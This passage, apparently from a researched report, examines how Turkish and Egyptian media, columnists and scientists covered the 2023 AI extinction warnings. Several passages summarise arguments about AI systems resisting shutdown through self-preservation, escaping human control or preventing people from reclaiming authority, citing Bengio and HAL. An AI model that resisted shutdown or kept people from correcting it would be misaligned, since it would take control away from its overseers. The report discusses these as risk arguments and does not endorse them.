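The journalists in the survey reported professional, technical, legal and credibility problems with using AI at work. Elaasser, Abo Oaf and Tayie (2024) looked into one of the causes in *Experts’ Perception of Artificial Intelligence Knowledge in Egyptian Newsrooms*. They interviewed academic and industry experts, as well as managers and journalists at Cairo 24, Al-Masry Al-Youm, the news site Masrawy and the sports site FilGoal. They found that the news organisations lacked a comprehensive understanding of AI and that training varied a good deal between them.

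The researchers chose the four outlets because they had already introduced AI into their work. Cairo 24, for example, had a project to produce stock-market news automatically. Outlets that had not tried AI probably knew less about it, so the finding may overstate how much Egyptian newsrooms in general knew. The researchers submitted their article in November 2023, so the interviews took place before the first warnings or within months of them.

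Elaasser and colleagues' interviews give only indirect support for the idea that Egyptian editors reprinted or ignored foreign warnings because they did not understand them. The researchers asked about AI as a newsroom tool, and the ethical concerns that came up were accuracy, copyright, bias and privacy. A journalist could know a lot about automated stock reports and have no view on whether a superintelligent system could be switched off. But when an agency sends a story about extinction, a desk where nobody follows the technology has little basis for judging it, and printing it unchanged is easiest. The same would apply to many newsrooms elsewhere.

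### Four Arabic outlets from outside Egypt

*News, Society, and Democracy* (2025), a paper for a sociology conference, covers a more relevant period, 30 April to 30 October 2023, which begins the day before Hinton's resignation became news and includes the extinction statement. But none of its four outlets (BBC Arabic, DW's Arabic service, Al Jazeera and CNBC's Arabic channel) is Egyptian, so it shows only what coverage was available to Egyptians in Arabic.

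Of the four outlets, Al Jazeera made the most use of positive frames, such as economic and social progress or AI as a personal assistant. The BBC made the most use of the dominant negative frames, which were ethical problems and the replacement of human workers. Overall, the outlets cited industry and business sources most often, especially Al Jazeera and CNBC, while DW and the BBC mainly cited AI scientists.

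The choice of sources could affect how outlets covered the warnings. A newsroom that calls companies will mostly hear about products, whereas one that called scientists in 2023 was quite likely to reach somebody who had signed a warning or who thought the warnings were nonsense. Extinction is not among the frames the paper names, even though it was most likely to appear in that period. All four outlets also preferred single events to wider context, and AI's effects on individuals to its effects on society. An outlet with those habits would tend to report Hinton's resignation and leave out the argument about why a capable system might be hard to stop.

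### Why the results differ

| Study | Texts | How the researchers chose them | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarısakaloğlu | 209 articles, Hürriyet and Sabah, 2019 | All AI articles searched; those naming opportunities or risks preferred | 68% in favourable frames |
| Atasever and Koçer | 50 articles, several Turkish sites, 2018–2023 | By hand from 14,000, with search words such as "risk" and "benefit" | Moral panic, as excitement or anxiety |
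| Nacaroğlu and Savcı | 30 texts, Euronews, BBC and CNN Türk, mostly 2023 | By hand, as typical examples | 53–60% threat |
| Köse and colleagues | 38 television items, January–April 2024 | Every AI item in the main bulletins | 71% positive |
| *Yapay Zeka-İşgücü Dinamiklerinin Sektörel Çerçevelenmesi* | 978 texts, six business publications, 2020–2025 | Texts on AI and the workforce | "Embedded optimism" |
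| Abdel-Hamid | Three Egyptian news sites, by 2022 | AI coverage by field of use | Ten fields of application |
| *News, Society, and Democracy* | Four Arabic outlets from outside Egypt, 2023 | AI coverage over six months | Positive frames at Al Jazeera, negative at the BBC |

The studies that report fear use small, hand-picked samples. Researchers writing about hope and fear will naturally choose articles that clearly express one or the other, and few would choose a story about a robot that makes coffee. Köse and colleagues had to include the robot because it was on the news. They found stories about gadgets and dead singers, and their method comes closest to showing what an ordinary viewer saw.

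The kind of outlet seems to matter too. In Nacaroğlu and Savcı's table, 23 of the 30 texts come from the Turkish services of the BBC and Euronews, and 16 of those 23 present AI as a threat. Only two of the seven from CNN Türk do. The foreign services translate much of their material from their English-language newsrooms, including Western worries about AI, whereas CNN Türk's items included one on a Turkish electricity company's safety system and one on ChatGPT's answers about water shortages in Turkey. Seven items are too few to rule out chance, and the researchers may have picked the foreign services' gloomier articles. However, the BBC also used negative frames more than the other outlets in the Arabic comparison.

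The samples' dates may well be part of the explanation too. The sample with the most threatening portrayal of AI is mostly from 2023, when prominent people were issuing warnings, and the two favourable ones are from 2019 and 2024. Turkish coverage may have become more worried in 2023 and calmed down afterwards. Dates cannot be the whole explanation, because Al Jazeera and the BBC differed from each other within the same six months of 2023. Separating the effects of date and outlet would require applying one set of categories to the same outlets over several years, which none of these studies does. Their findings therefore apply to particular samples and do not establish whether Turkish media in general are optimistic about AI or afraid of it.

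The word "threat" is also too broad. If Nacaroğlu and Savcı had used separate headings for jobs, crime, loss of control and extinction, their result might have resembled the others, with much worry about jobs and little about extinction.

### A comparison with six other countries

Low coverage of extinction would be more interesting if newspapers in the countries where the warnings originated had covered it much more. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 31,252 English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to find articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects by the risk categories of the MIT Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks.

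Socioeconomic and environmental risks, a category that includes damage to employment, were the most prominent overall, though less so in Indian and Israeli outlets than in the other four countries. Within the United States, left-leaning outlets gave most space to these risks, while right-leaning ones were more concerned with malicious use. British and American newspapers mostly worried about the same sort of risk as Turkish ones, so the recurring concern about work in the Turkish studies does not show that Turkish newsrooms had missed the Western debate.

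The comparison includes neither Turkey nor Egypt, and Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they had identified, partly because many of the rest were behind paywalls. Their sample therefore probably under-represents newspapers that charge for access. They also counted only negative effects, so their ranking of risks cannot be compared with the 68 or 71 percent of favourable items in the Turkish studies. A Turkish or Egyptian researcher could still use their categories to produce figures for loss of control that could be compared across countries.

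## Commentators who called the warnings hype, fear or a Western concern

Columns and essays can show why somebody doubted a warning, which counting frames does not. In Egypt, several writers have told readers not to fear AI, or to fear something other than the machines. Three searches found no Turkish columnist or television guest who dismissed the warnings, but such people may well exist. The longest Turkish argument is an academic paper by a doctoral student, which probably reached far fewer people than a newspaper column would have.

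Few of these writers responded directly to the pause letter or the extinction statement, so their texts are better evidence of which doubts were circulating than of what people in Turkey or Egypt thought of Hinton's reasons.

### Films as the source of the fear

Alghalban (2025), in *Beyond the tech hype*, blames films about cyborgs and machines that long to be human for spreading "myths, misconceptions and misinformation". Laila Abdel Aal Alghalban is a professor of linguistics at Kafr el-Sheikh University, and the Egyptian Gazette published her essay on 11 May 2025. She starts from the idea that people's attitudes to technology depend on what they read, watch and hear, most of which is produced by powerful institutions such as the BBC and Hollywood. In her view, whether people and machines will ever fight for power is "still a matter of assumptions", and people still have the upper hand.

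Her evidence about the BBC is thin. After what she calls "a very casual look", she lists five early headlines as examples of fear. One was reassuring, reporting that a research chief at Microsoft did not believe out-of-control AI would kill us. Another reported that a Google program had beaten a champion at the board game Go. By 2018 and 2019, she writes, stories about benefits such as cancer treatment outnumbered the gloomy ones. She mentions no later years, and the essay does not refer to the warnings of 2023, although it appeared two years after them.

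Films probably do affect how people imagine AI. *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025) gives the example of HAL, the computer with its own agenda in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which influenced ideas about talking machines in 1968. People who have seen the film may find a warning about AI easier to picture, and perhaps easier to believe.

But a belief that comes from a film can still be true. Bengio's argument requires only a machine with a reason to avoid being switched off, not one with feelings or a wish to rule. HAL turns on the astronauts when they plan to disconnect it, which is close to what Bengio describes, but the resemblance makes his argument neither stronger nor weaker. Films can also lead audiences to expect killer robots, so that they might not notice a slower threat. *Will AI really destroy humanity?*, an AFP report in the Inquirer, noted that Hollywood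 disasters are sudden and dramatic, and asked what would happen if humanity's end were slow and quiet.

Alghalban's claim that people still control the technology is better supported, at least for the systems she had in mind. The break-ins of 2026 gave readers a reason to worry that did not come from a film, but they fell far short of a struggle for supremacy.

Her essay argues for more realistic coverage, but in the last paragraph she unexpectedly remarks that stories about AI's benefits make people accept it. She asks readers to think about the motive, and answers that such stories serve "the dominant groups, the elites".

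### Kaprol's argument that fear serves the powerful

The Turkish researcher Aslı Kaprol also thinks that powerful groups shape discourse, but she came to the opposite conclusion, that the fearful stories serve those groups. *Yapay Zekâ Haberleri Aracılığıyla Medyada Distopyanın İnşası ve Hegemonik Etkileri* (The construction of dystopia in the media through AI news and its hegemonic effects) (Kaprol, 2024) examines news from April to June 2023. Kaprol, then a doctoral student in radio, television and film at Marmara University in Istanbul, wrote the paper in June 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement, and it came out a year later.

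The term "hegemony" comes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who argued that a ruling class uses force but also wins the consent of the people it rules, because schools, religion and the press make its ideas seem natural. Kaprol combines this with Michel Foucault's *dispositif*, a network of statements, institutions, laws and practices through which power works. She takes the idea of a "discourse of fear" from the American sociologist David Altheide, who held that its main effect is a feeling of chaos and lost control. Kaprol adds that this feeling makes it easier for governments to restrict civil liberties.

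Her argument has five steps, although she puts the last two partly as questions:

1. People in power need consent, and the media are the most effective means of producing it.
2. In the spring of 2023, news about AI used the language of danger and attributed speculation to famous experts, which made it more convincing.
3. Readers learned to see AI as an enemy, onto which they could project the evil they did not want to see in themselves.
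4. People who feel threatened may consent to controls they would otherwise refuse, such as constant surveillance.
5. The fear therefore serves whoever would run those controls.

For the second step she searched Google for *yapay zekâ* ("artificial intelligence") and "ChatGPT". She doesn't say how many texts she found or how she chose among them, though she acknowledges that Google personalises its results. She discusses eight headlines in some detail.

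| Outlet | Headline in English | Source of the warning | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTV | "Doomsday scenario from artificial intelligence" | Ameca, a humanoid robot | Robots control people without their noticing |
| Sözcü | "Worrying statement from ChatGPT's creator: We won't be able to stop it" | Sam Altman | A threat to humanity's existence |
| Independent Türkçe | "AI could destroy all civilisations" | Mark Bailey, a scientist | AI that nobody can control |
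| Donanımhaber | "ChatGPT's boss warned about AI: We are worried" | Altman and Gary Marcus | Disinformation and lost jobs |
| Tarihistan | "AI is hacking humanity" | Yuval Noah Harari | Illusion and the end of democratic debate |
| ShiftDelete | "ChatGPT's CEO gave a date: AI will take your job!" | OpenAI's management | Unemployment, even among experts |
| Gazete Oksijen | "IBM will stop employing people for jobs AI can do" | Arvind Krishna, head of IBM | About 7,800 jobs in five years |
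| Gazete Duvar | "AI could surpass humanity within the next 10 years" | Altman | An existential threat |

The list also shows that Sözcü, an opposition newspaper, and the independent site Gazete Duvar were publishing warnings about AI in the spring of 2023. Kaprol also cites a 4 May report on Hinton from the news site Artı Gerçek. So the warnings also appeared in outlets that were not close to the government, although none of the eight headlines is about the extinction statement itself.

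Kaprol's strongest criticism is of the NTV story. Somebody in England had asked the robot to describe a scenario that would end humanity, and it did. She points out that the report did not explain why anyone had asked for a nightmare rather than a good future. A chatbot in a robot's body telling a horror story on request is not evidence of danger, but an editor who puts "doomsday" in the headline encourages readers to think it is.

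Kaprol's reading of the Sözcü article is much less convincing. According to her own summary, Altman said that preventing superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. He was explaining why prevention would be difficult, but she writes that the article *proposes* a surveillance society. This matters because her fourth step goes from fear to surveillance, and this is the only one of the eight stories in which she finds such a proposal.

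She also thinks Gazete Duvar's story was more frightening because it included a comparison to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Altman had suggested as a model for an international AI body. The comparison does imply that AI is dangerous, but Altman was suggesting a way to reduce the danger. He also proposed a new American agency staffed by AI experts, and she asks a good question about who would choose its members.

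Kaprol leaves unclear who benefits. She mentions "dominant powers" and their "capitalist dreams", but also worries that fear will turn the public against useful technology and lead to restrictive policies. Those outcomes would hurt companies that sell AI. Both claims could be true if governments gained surveillance powers while companies lost customers, or if the richest companies gained from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. She does not choose between these explanations, which would need different evidence.

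Kaprol also shares some of the fears of the people whose warnings she distrusts. She borrows an argument from Immanuel Kant, who read the story of Eden as the moment when people became able to choose, and therefore able to do evil. If he was right, she reasons, a truly intelligent machine would have the same capacity, and a wholly benevolent one is a contradiction. A few pages later, though, she doubts that AI will ever surpass the human mind outside films. On weapons she follows Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. She writes that autonomous weapons could become cheap enough to be the Kalashnikovs of the future.

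The best reply to Kaprol's paper is that a warning can serve somebody's interests and still be correct, just as a doctor who sells vaccines may be right about an epidemic. Kaprol also infers the effect on readers from the headlines. She rightly calls this effect a possibility, and would need evidence about audiences to show it. If discourse theory can explain both the cheerful coverage and the fearful coverage as serving elites, as a comparison with Alghalban suggests, we cannot tell from the tone which explanation is right. We would have to find out who pushed for the stories and what they gained from them.

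Matt Vetter, Brent Lucia and Varshil Patel, researchers in the United States, published a similar argument with a clearer sample. According to a university news item, IUP's *Vetter Publishes on ChatGPT Imaginary* (2025), they described "a designed cycle of fear" in 115 American news articles from the five months after ChatGPT's release. They sorted the fears into categories such as bad actors, rapid change and threats to the teaching of writing. Extinction was not a separate category, and the articles were published before the extinction statement.

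### Whether the warnings advertise AI

The most common Western version of the hype objection is about money. Undark, an American science magazine, wrote that "Doomsaying is great marketing." A warning that AI might end human existence implies that the people building it are doing important work. Businesses and schools may then fear being left behind, and a government may decide that it cannot let China develop the technology first. The Los Angeles Times complained of a "science fiction-infused marketing frenzy" on 31 March 2023, and two months later it asked in a headline whether the extinction statement was a ploy.

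Ehab Saber's column *There Is No Need To Fear Artificial Intelligence*, in the state-controlled Egyptian newspaper Al-Watan, comes closest to this objection. The column is dated 20 July, and Saber calls the social network Threads "newly launched" in it, so it must be from 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement. He asked readers not to overstate what AI can do. Saber, who used AI in his own work to analyse and summarise texts, argued that it depends on the information people feed it and cannot produce knowledge from nothing. But he did not say who was exaggerating or accuse the companies of advertising.

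The obvious reply to Saber is that the warnings were mostly about future systems, and that a system may do harm with knowledge people already have. The AFP report in the Inquirer described researchers who used AI to look for new drugs and, as an experiment, had it search for harmful molecules instead. It produced 40,000 potentially poisonous ones in less than six hours. Joanna Bryson, an AI expert at the Hertie School in Berlin, could imagine somebody using AI to spread a poison faster, but she called it "a horrible, awful weapon" and not an existential threat. Her answer defends Saber's position better than his own does, because she accepts that AI is powerful and doubts only that it threatens human existence.

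The commercial motive fits some signatories well. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei ran companies that needed investors, customers and friendly regulators. Altman or his management team supplied the warning in four of the eight stories in Kaprol's sample, so his company got publicity in Turkey by warning about its own product.

The objection does not fit Hinton, who had left Google a month before he signed and had no product to sell. Goudarzi listed him as an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. A retired scientist might still enjoy attention, but a scientist who denied the danger could have the same motive. A better version of the objection is that Hinton is sincere and the companies profit from his warning anyway. This explains why OpenAI might welcome the warning, but does not show that it is mistaken.

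Commercial interest is also a poor guide because people on both sides have one. The AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that Yann LeCun called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". His employer, Meta, had its own reasons to want the public not to worry about AI. In the same article, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, called much of the talk "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". Her criticism is more useful because someone can answer it with analysis.

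Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had also signed the extinction statement, although he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the sentence as describing "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and the headlines surprised him. The signatures therefore made the signatories seem to agree more than they did, which is a kind of hype that requires no commercial motive.

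### A pause and the countries that started late

A country that buys most of its AI from abroad has a reason to distrust a pause, because the leaders could keep their advantage while everyone else waited. We found no Turkish or Egyptian commentator who used this argument against the pause letter, but Hossam Badrawi (2026) came close to it in *AI: New religion or rising power?*, an essay for Al-Ahram. Badrawi, a physician and politician who chaired the education and scientific research committee of Egypt's parliament from 2000 to 2005, complained that a few companies, laboratories and digitally dominant states decide "what is developed, what is restricted". He wanted many more people to help decide what AI is for, through better education and international talks on governance, but he did not want to halt the technology.

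The pause the letter requested would have barely affected Turkey or Egypt, because no laboratory in either country is known to have been training anything more powerful than GPT-4 in the spring of 2023. Laboratories below that threshold could have kept working while the leading ones waited, which would have slightly helped them catch up. Altman, whose company was in the lead, did not sign. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* noted when the extinction statement came out that nobody had paused.

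The objection becomes much stronger if the limit is permanent. In the Sözcü story that Kaprol discusses, Altman said that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and that the number of builders is growing. If governments kept a fixed threshold for long enough, a laboratory in Istanbul or Cairo would reach it and have to stop, while companies that had crossed it earlier might keep what they had built. Some of the letter's other demands, such as liability for harm, could also burden a small laboratory more than Google. But the leading companies do not welcome every rule. Undark noted that Altman had threatened to withdraw from Europe if regulation there became too burdensome.

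Badrawi's complaint still holds under this test, because it is mostly about who decides. The same few companies would have stayed in charge with or without a six-month pause on new systems.

### Jobs, surveillance and the harms of today

The Turkish and Egyptian writers most often discuss harms that have already begun. In September 2023 the Egyptian journalist and businessman Imad Eddine Adib told a media conference in Dubai that his industry's future looked neither promising nor safe. He worried about fake news and warned that everyone carrying a smartphone was under supervision, according to Arab News' *Egyptian journalist warns of threat posed by AI to media sector* (2023). He called himself a "crazy pessimist", but he was talking about newspapers. Saber, who told readers not to be afraid, also described AI's dangers as "plentiful and frightening", referring to doctored images and videos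 that put people in places they have never been.

Ali Ergur (2024), a sociologist at Galatasaray University in Istanbul, argued that faster and wider automation lowers the value of labour in every field, and so helps companies cut their wage bills and raise profits. His essay, *Yeni Bir Toplumsallığa Doğru Teknoloji, Yapay Zekâ ve İnsan-Sonrasılık* (Towards a new sociality: technology, AI and the posthuman), appeared in a medical association's bulletin, so it was not aimed at newspaper readers.

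These writers disagree about jobs. The Media Line's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Jobs*, a translation of a column in the Egyptian daily Al-Masry Al-Youm, called claims that AI will dominate the workplace "unfounded". It compared today's worries with those of secretaries and accountants when office software arrived. The comparison partly undercuts the column's argument, since the column accepts that large numbers of them did lose their jobs.

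Critics often argue that the extinction warnings draw attention away from such harms. Evidence from the Turkish press does not support this well. Half of Kaprol's eight headlines introduce stories about jobs, disinformation or democracy, and the content analyses found far more concern about work than about extinction. Attention could still be scarce elsewhere, such as in a ministry with only three people working on AI, where a long-term danger might take up their time. The most natural reply is a question that Undark expected some readers to ask, "Must it be one or the other?" The pause letter itself included questions about propaganda and the automation of jobs.

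In a 2024 item, EnterpriseAM quoted Christopher White, the head of an American laboratory, and added that 350 scientists and other notable figures had signed the extinction statement "just in case". It then gave its own view that AI might leave humanity alive but destroy "the social rules that govern humanity", saying that people already spend less time together despite all their means of communication. That concern doesn't help a reader judge whether the signatories were right.

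Badrawi tried to replace the fear of extinction in a revolt by machines like Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, with the fear that people would gradually give up moral responsibility because "the system calculates better". Banks, news sites, hospitals and security services would follow algorithms whose aims few people had chosen. He wanted readers to ask who defines the machines' criteria.

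Badrawi's argument is closer to Bengio's than he seems to think. He wrote that a system told to maximise an objective without ethical limits can produce results "strikingly indifferent to human values". A badly specified goal of this kind is one of Bengio's four routes to disaster. Another is self-preservation, on which Badrawi is inconsistent. He first wrote that AI systems "pursue self-preservation" and later that AI does not seek survival. Badrawi also assumes that people who have handed over authority can take it back once they understand what they have done, whereas Bengio worries that a capable enough system might prevent them. Education and wider participation may be enough if Badrawi is right, but otherwise they have to come before anyone hands over the authority.

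At least one Egyptian commentator took the danger seriously. Moustafa Hussein Kamel, a Cairo University professor and former environment minister, asked in *Artificial Intelligence Humanity’s Loyal Servant-or Its New Master* whether people were about to lose control to a machine intelligence. He thought it might become the world's "new master".

### Whether fear turns the public against AI

Kaprol expects frightening news to create prejudice against AI's benefits. *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, an article in the American newsletter The Batch, makes the narrower claim that talk of extinction scares young people away from working in the field. Atasever and Koçer similarly call for an end to "moral panic", although they counted excitement as well as anxiety. All these claims concern effects on readers, so studying headlines cannot test them.

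The one relevant survey for Egypt, *The Use of AI Tools and Egyptian Youth Awareness Level* (Elwakil, Youssef and Osman, 2026), questioned 436 young Egyptians. Many reported using AI for study, entertainment and creative work, and the researchers worried more that young people would trust it too much than that they would refuse it. They also cite a 2022 survey by Egypt's communications ministry, conducted before the warnings, in which more than 70 percent of young people regularly used AI-driven apps. That figure includes the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, so some of these users may not have known they were using AI.

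Elwakil and colleagues' survey does not suggest that young people are frightened of AI, but people can use a technology and still fear it, as many do with cars and social media. The survey covers only the young, who usually take up new tools first, and it cannot show whether respondents who had read about extinction felt differently from those who had not.

A better test would be large international polls, such as the Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll, the 2025 study of trust in AI by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, and the polls by Ipsos and Pew, but international polls do not always include Egypt. To test Kaprol's claim, researchers would need answers to the same question in the same country from before and after the spring of 2023. Even a clear rise in worry would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT spread in the same months and people may have been reacting to the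 product. Without that comparison, researchers can only guess whether the warnings made Turks or Egyptians hostile to AI.

### How often "Western" was the objection

None of the four commentaries that make a general argument about fear of AI, by Kaprol, Alghalban, Saber and Badrawi, rejects a warning because it came from the West. Alghalban criticises two Western institutions as examples of powerful media, not because they are Western. Kaprol blames capital and those who hold power. Badrawi mentions the gap between developed and developing countries only before turning to what he considers a newer one, between people who write algorithms and people who live within them.

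*Kültüre Karşı Yapay Zekâ* (Artificial intelligence against culture; Kürkçüoğlu, 2024) examines the ideas behind AI research, including the singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence. Its full title also mentions the "Jetsons fallacy", after the American cartoon about a family of the future. The work is mainly about what such ideas could do to culture, so it is of little use in judging the warnings.

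Borrowing from Western critics is somewhat easier to find. Alghalban took her history of AI myths from a Guardian article, and EnterpriseAM took White's remarks from Lifewire, an American technology site. Kaprol borrowed from social theorists, not from critics of the 2023 warnings. Saber cited nobody, and Badrawi began with a saying by the Egyptian writer Abbas Mahmoud al-Akkad that everything that crosses the mind is possible.

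Western doubts also reached editors through the same news agencies as the warnings. The Star's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023), an AFP report of 31 March, covers critics' accusation that the pause letter misrepresented an academic paper. The report came out two days after the letter became news, so an Egyptian or Turkish subscriber to AFP could have printed both that week. Most of the published objections were also Western, so anyone who dismissed the warnings for being Western would have had to dismiss those objections too.

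Brandeis University in the United States published an interview with Nagla Rizk, an economist at the American University in Cairo, and the anthropologist Omer Shah (Rizk and Shah 2024). Its introduction makes a different complaint about the West, that debates about AI since ChatGPT have rarely dealt with the Middle East, although the region is increasingly using and developing the technology. The interview then covers AI in Egyptian and Saudi life, including farming and pilgrimage.

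## Scientists and campaigners who voiced the risk

None of the four Turkish and three Egyptian news reports on the 2023 warnings quoted a scientist from either country. Either the editors did not look for one, or there were hardly any to find. The signature lists give a rough indication of which, because Turkish and Egyptian scientists could sign a warning whether or not a journalist had contacted them.

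### Counting the signatures

The Future of Life Institute counts 31,810 signatures on the pause letter. SchoolsCompared (2023), an education site in the United Arab Emirates, still hosts an early version of the list, which it reposted on 29 March 2023, the day the letter became news. That copy has roughly a thousand names, about 3 percent of the later total. The only signatory found in it who gave a Turkish university was Hüseyin Gürkan Abalı of Mersin University, who described himself as an academic. A research assistant and a data protection specialist with Turkish names gave no country, so the true number may be a little higher. No signatory found in it gave an Egyptian institution.

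The first thousand signatories included one with a Turkish affiliation and none with an Egyptian one, which is too few to estimate the totals among all 31,810. Even if those thousand had been a random sample, the counts would be compatible with a Turkish total from 1 to about 180 and an Egyptian total of up to about 100. They were not a random sample, since the first people to sign were probably those whom the Institute and its contacts already knew.

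Several academics also appear twice on the early list, and one signatory has a description identical to that of the former American senator Timothy Wirth. The Future of Life Institute says that all signatures it publishes go through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. It reserves the label "verified" for people it has contacted directly or who have declared their support in public. The duplicates suggest that the institute had not finished these checks by 29 March. Nothing suggests that Abalı's entry is false, but the copy alone can't prove that he signed.

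The Center for AI Safety said in 2023 that it had confirmed the signatories of the extinction statement by email or personal contact. The main list it displayed in October 2024 has several hundred names, most with a post and an employer, and none of the employers is a Turkish or Egyptian institution. In a keyword search, the only match for "Cairo" is Ramy Youssef, an American comedian whose production company is called Cairo Cowboy, and the only match for "Turk" is Nury Turkel, a Uyghur American lawyer at a research institute in Washington.

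People elsewhere in the region and outside computer science did sign the statement. They included a chemistry professor at the Georgian Technical University and three academics at the Hebrew University and the Technion in Israel. Other signatories came from universities in Bangladesh, Colombia and the Philippines.

Turkish support was easier to find two years later. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross. Its *Individual Signatories* page lists at least five people at Turkish universities.

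| Text | Names covered | At Turkish institutions | At Egyptian institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | About 1,000, from 29 March 2023 | One academic | None found |
| Extinction statement | Several hundred, from October 2024 | None found | None found |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Several hundred individuals | At least five people at universities, and several elsewhere | None found |

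It is hard to tell what somebody thought from the fact that they didn't sign the extinction statement. A professor may never have heard of it, or may have read it and thought it was nonsense. Even a signature is ambiguous, since Bruce Schneier signed without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

### Scientists who signed from abroad

Erol Gelenbe is the clearest case of a Turkish scientist who supported the warnings. He signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, where he gave the Polish Academy of Sciences as his employer. His name comes fairly late in the Center's undated list, so he may have signed after the first Turkish reports came out. That would not explain his absence from later articles, since Turkish journalists could by then have asked him for a local scientist's view of extinction.

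Several other signatories of the extinction statement have Turkish names and work at foreign universities: Atılım Güneş Baydin at Oxford, Tolga Birdal at Imperial College London, Erdem Bıyık at the University of Southern California, Ersin Uzun at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Sinan Aral at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Baydin had already signed the pause letter, and Birdal later signed the Red Lines call. Mohamed Elmasry, an emeritus professor of computer engineering at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and Gamaleldin Elsayed, a researcher at Google DeepMind, have names that are common in Egypt.

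Five scientists with Turkish names signed from Britain and the United States, while nobody on the list signed from Turkey. A name is poor evidence of where somebody comes from, however, and the Center lists employers rather than birthplaces. Some of the people named in this section may have grown up abroad and have no connection with a university in Turkey or Egypt.

### AI Safety Türkiye and the call for red lines

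AI Safety Türkiye, a Turkish group that campaigns specifically on the dangers of AI, explains in *Küresel Kırmızı Çizgiler Çağrısı* (Global Red Lines Call) why it signed the Red Lines call as an organisation. It wants clear, binding international limits on the most dangerous uses of AI. It writes that existing models already tend to increase cybercrime and mislead their users. It also cites experts who expect more advanced systems to weaken the security of critical infrastructure, create unforeseen dangers and help people develop biological weapons.

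AI Safety Türkiye also says that AI development should not stop entirely. It believes that preventing the risks is the way to get the benefits, and it wants AI to be productive in areas beyond human capacity. A newspaper would therefore be wrong to present the group as opponents of AI. Its position is consistent with the pause letter, which did not ask for a general halt either.

AI Safety Türkiye cites treaties on nuclear and biological weapons as evidence that countries can cooperate against a global danger. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's press release had used nuclear war to convey the size of the risk. The Turkish argument is easier to defend because it requires only that treaties have worked to some extent, not that AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon.

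The post does not mention extinction or permanent loss of human control, so it cannot be cited as a Turkish warning of extinction. It refers to the "greatest harm to humanity", but an engineered disease could kill a great many people without killing everyone. The members may still think extinction possible, since campaigners sometimes leave out their worst fear to win wider support.

The academics who signed the Red Lines call as individuals include Haluk Levent, a professor of economics at Istanbul Bilgi University; Selin Süar, an associate professor of digital game design at Istanbul Aydın University; and Merve Alagöz, a researcher at Galatasaray University. An education specialist at the İzmir Institute of Technology and a student at Istanbul University also signed, as did Özge Karadağ, a professor of public health who lists her employer as "BAU", probably Bahçeşehir University in Istanbul.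 None of the six lists a computer science department.

Outside the universities, Mehmet Atakan Foça, who founded the Turkish fact-checking site Teyit, and Arzu Öztürk Eberliköse, a chief expert at the state research council TÜBİTAK, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Many of the Turkish names appear close together in the list. If the list is in order of signing, somebody was probably circulating the call in Turkey at the time. AI Safety Türkiye is an obvious candidate, but the list does not show who it was.

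Turkish coverage made little use of local support for the Red Lines call. Daily Sabah mentioned the call near the end of an article about another open letter, the Future of Life Institute's demand for a ban on developing superintelligence. It attributed the call to "AI researchers and sector workers" and did not mention AI Safety Türkiye or any Turkish signatory in that passage. Yet according to AI Safety Türkiye, the call's supporters included Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate from Istanbul. The people listed in the article's keywords were Prince Harry, Meghan Markle, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon. The description of the call could easily have come from a news agency, in which case Daily Sabah's editors would have had to add the Turkish connection themselves.

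### Scientists at home

Cem Say, a computer scientist at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, is one of Turkey's best-known public explainers of AI. Other writers cite his 2022 book for the view that people remain in control of AI. The book came out before the pause letter, so Say was not responding to the warnings of 2023, and second-hand citations are weak evidence of his full argument.

The image of the steering wheel can also be read as either a description of AI today or a prediction about its future. As a description, it means that the people who build and use AI are responsible for what it does, which is reasonable for today's systems and which many signatories would accept. The prediction is that people will still be in control when AI systems plan better than they do. Bengio's argument challenges only the prediction, so anyone who quotes Say against the extinction warnings needs to show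 that he was making that prediction.

Melahat Bilge Demirköz, a particle physicist at the Middle East Technical University in Ankara, has the most prominent official role. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly elected her to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. According to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regarding the Election of Prof. Dr. Melahat Bilge Demirköz* (2026), the panel is to provide scientific and impartial assessments of AI's governance, risks and potential. The ministry welcomed her election, saying it demonstrated the importance Turkey attaches to multilateral work on AI.

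The ministry did not quote Demirköz or describe her opinions. Her seat on a panel that assesses risks does not mean she thinks extinction is likely, or even possible, and a newspaper would need an interview to support calling her a Turkish voice in the extinction debate. The panel's findings, when published, may not show her view either, because a joint text by many scientists need not match what any one of them believes. Experts have also given evidence on AI to the Turkish parliament, but parliament is a different audience from newspaper readers.

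The closest Egyptian equivalent is Moustafa Hussein Kamel of Cairo University, who asked about losing control to a machine intelligence. His question concerns existential risk, but he did not claim that everyone would die. The most useful addition to the record would be interviews with computer scientists at Cairo, Ain Shams or Alexandria universities, if Arabic newspapers or talk shows ran any. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs named only Demirköz in its statement, which does not show whether an Egyptian also sits on the UN panel.

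### Gawdat, Acemoglu and Tufekci

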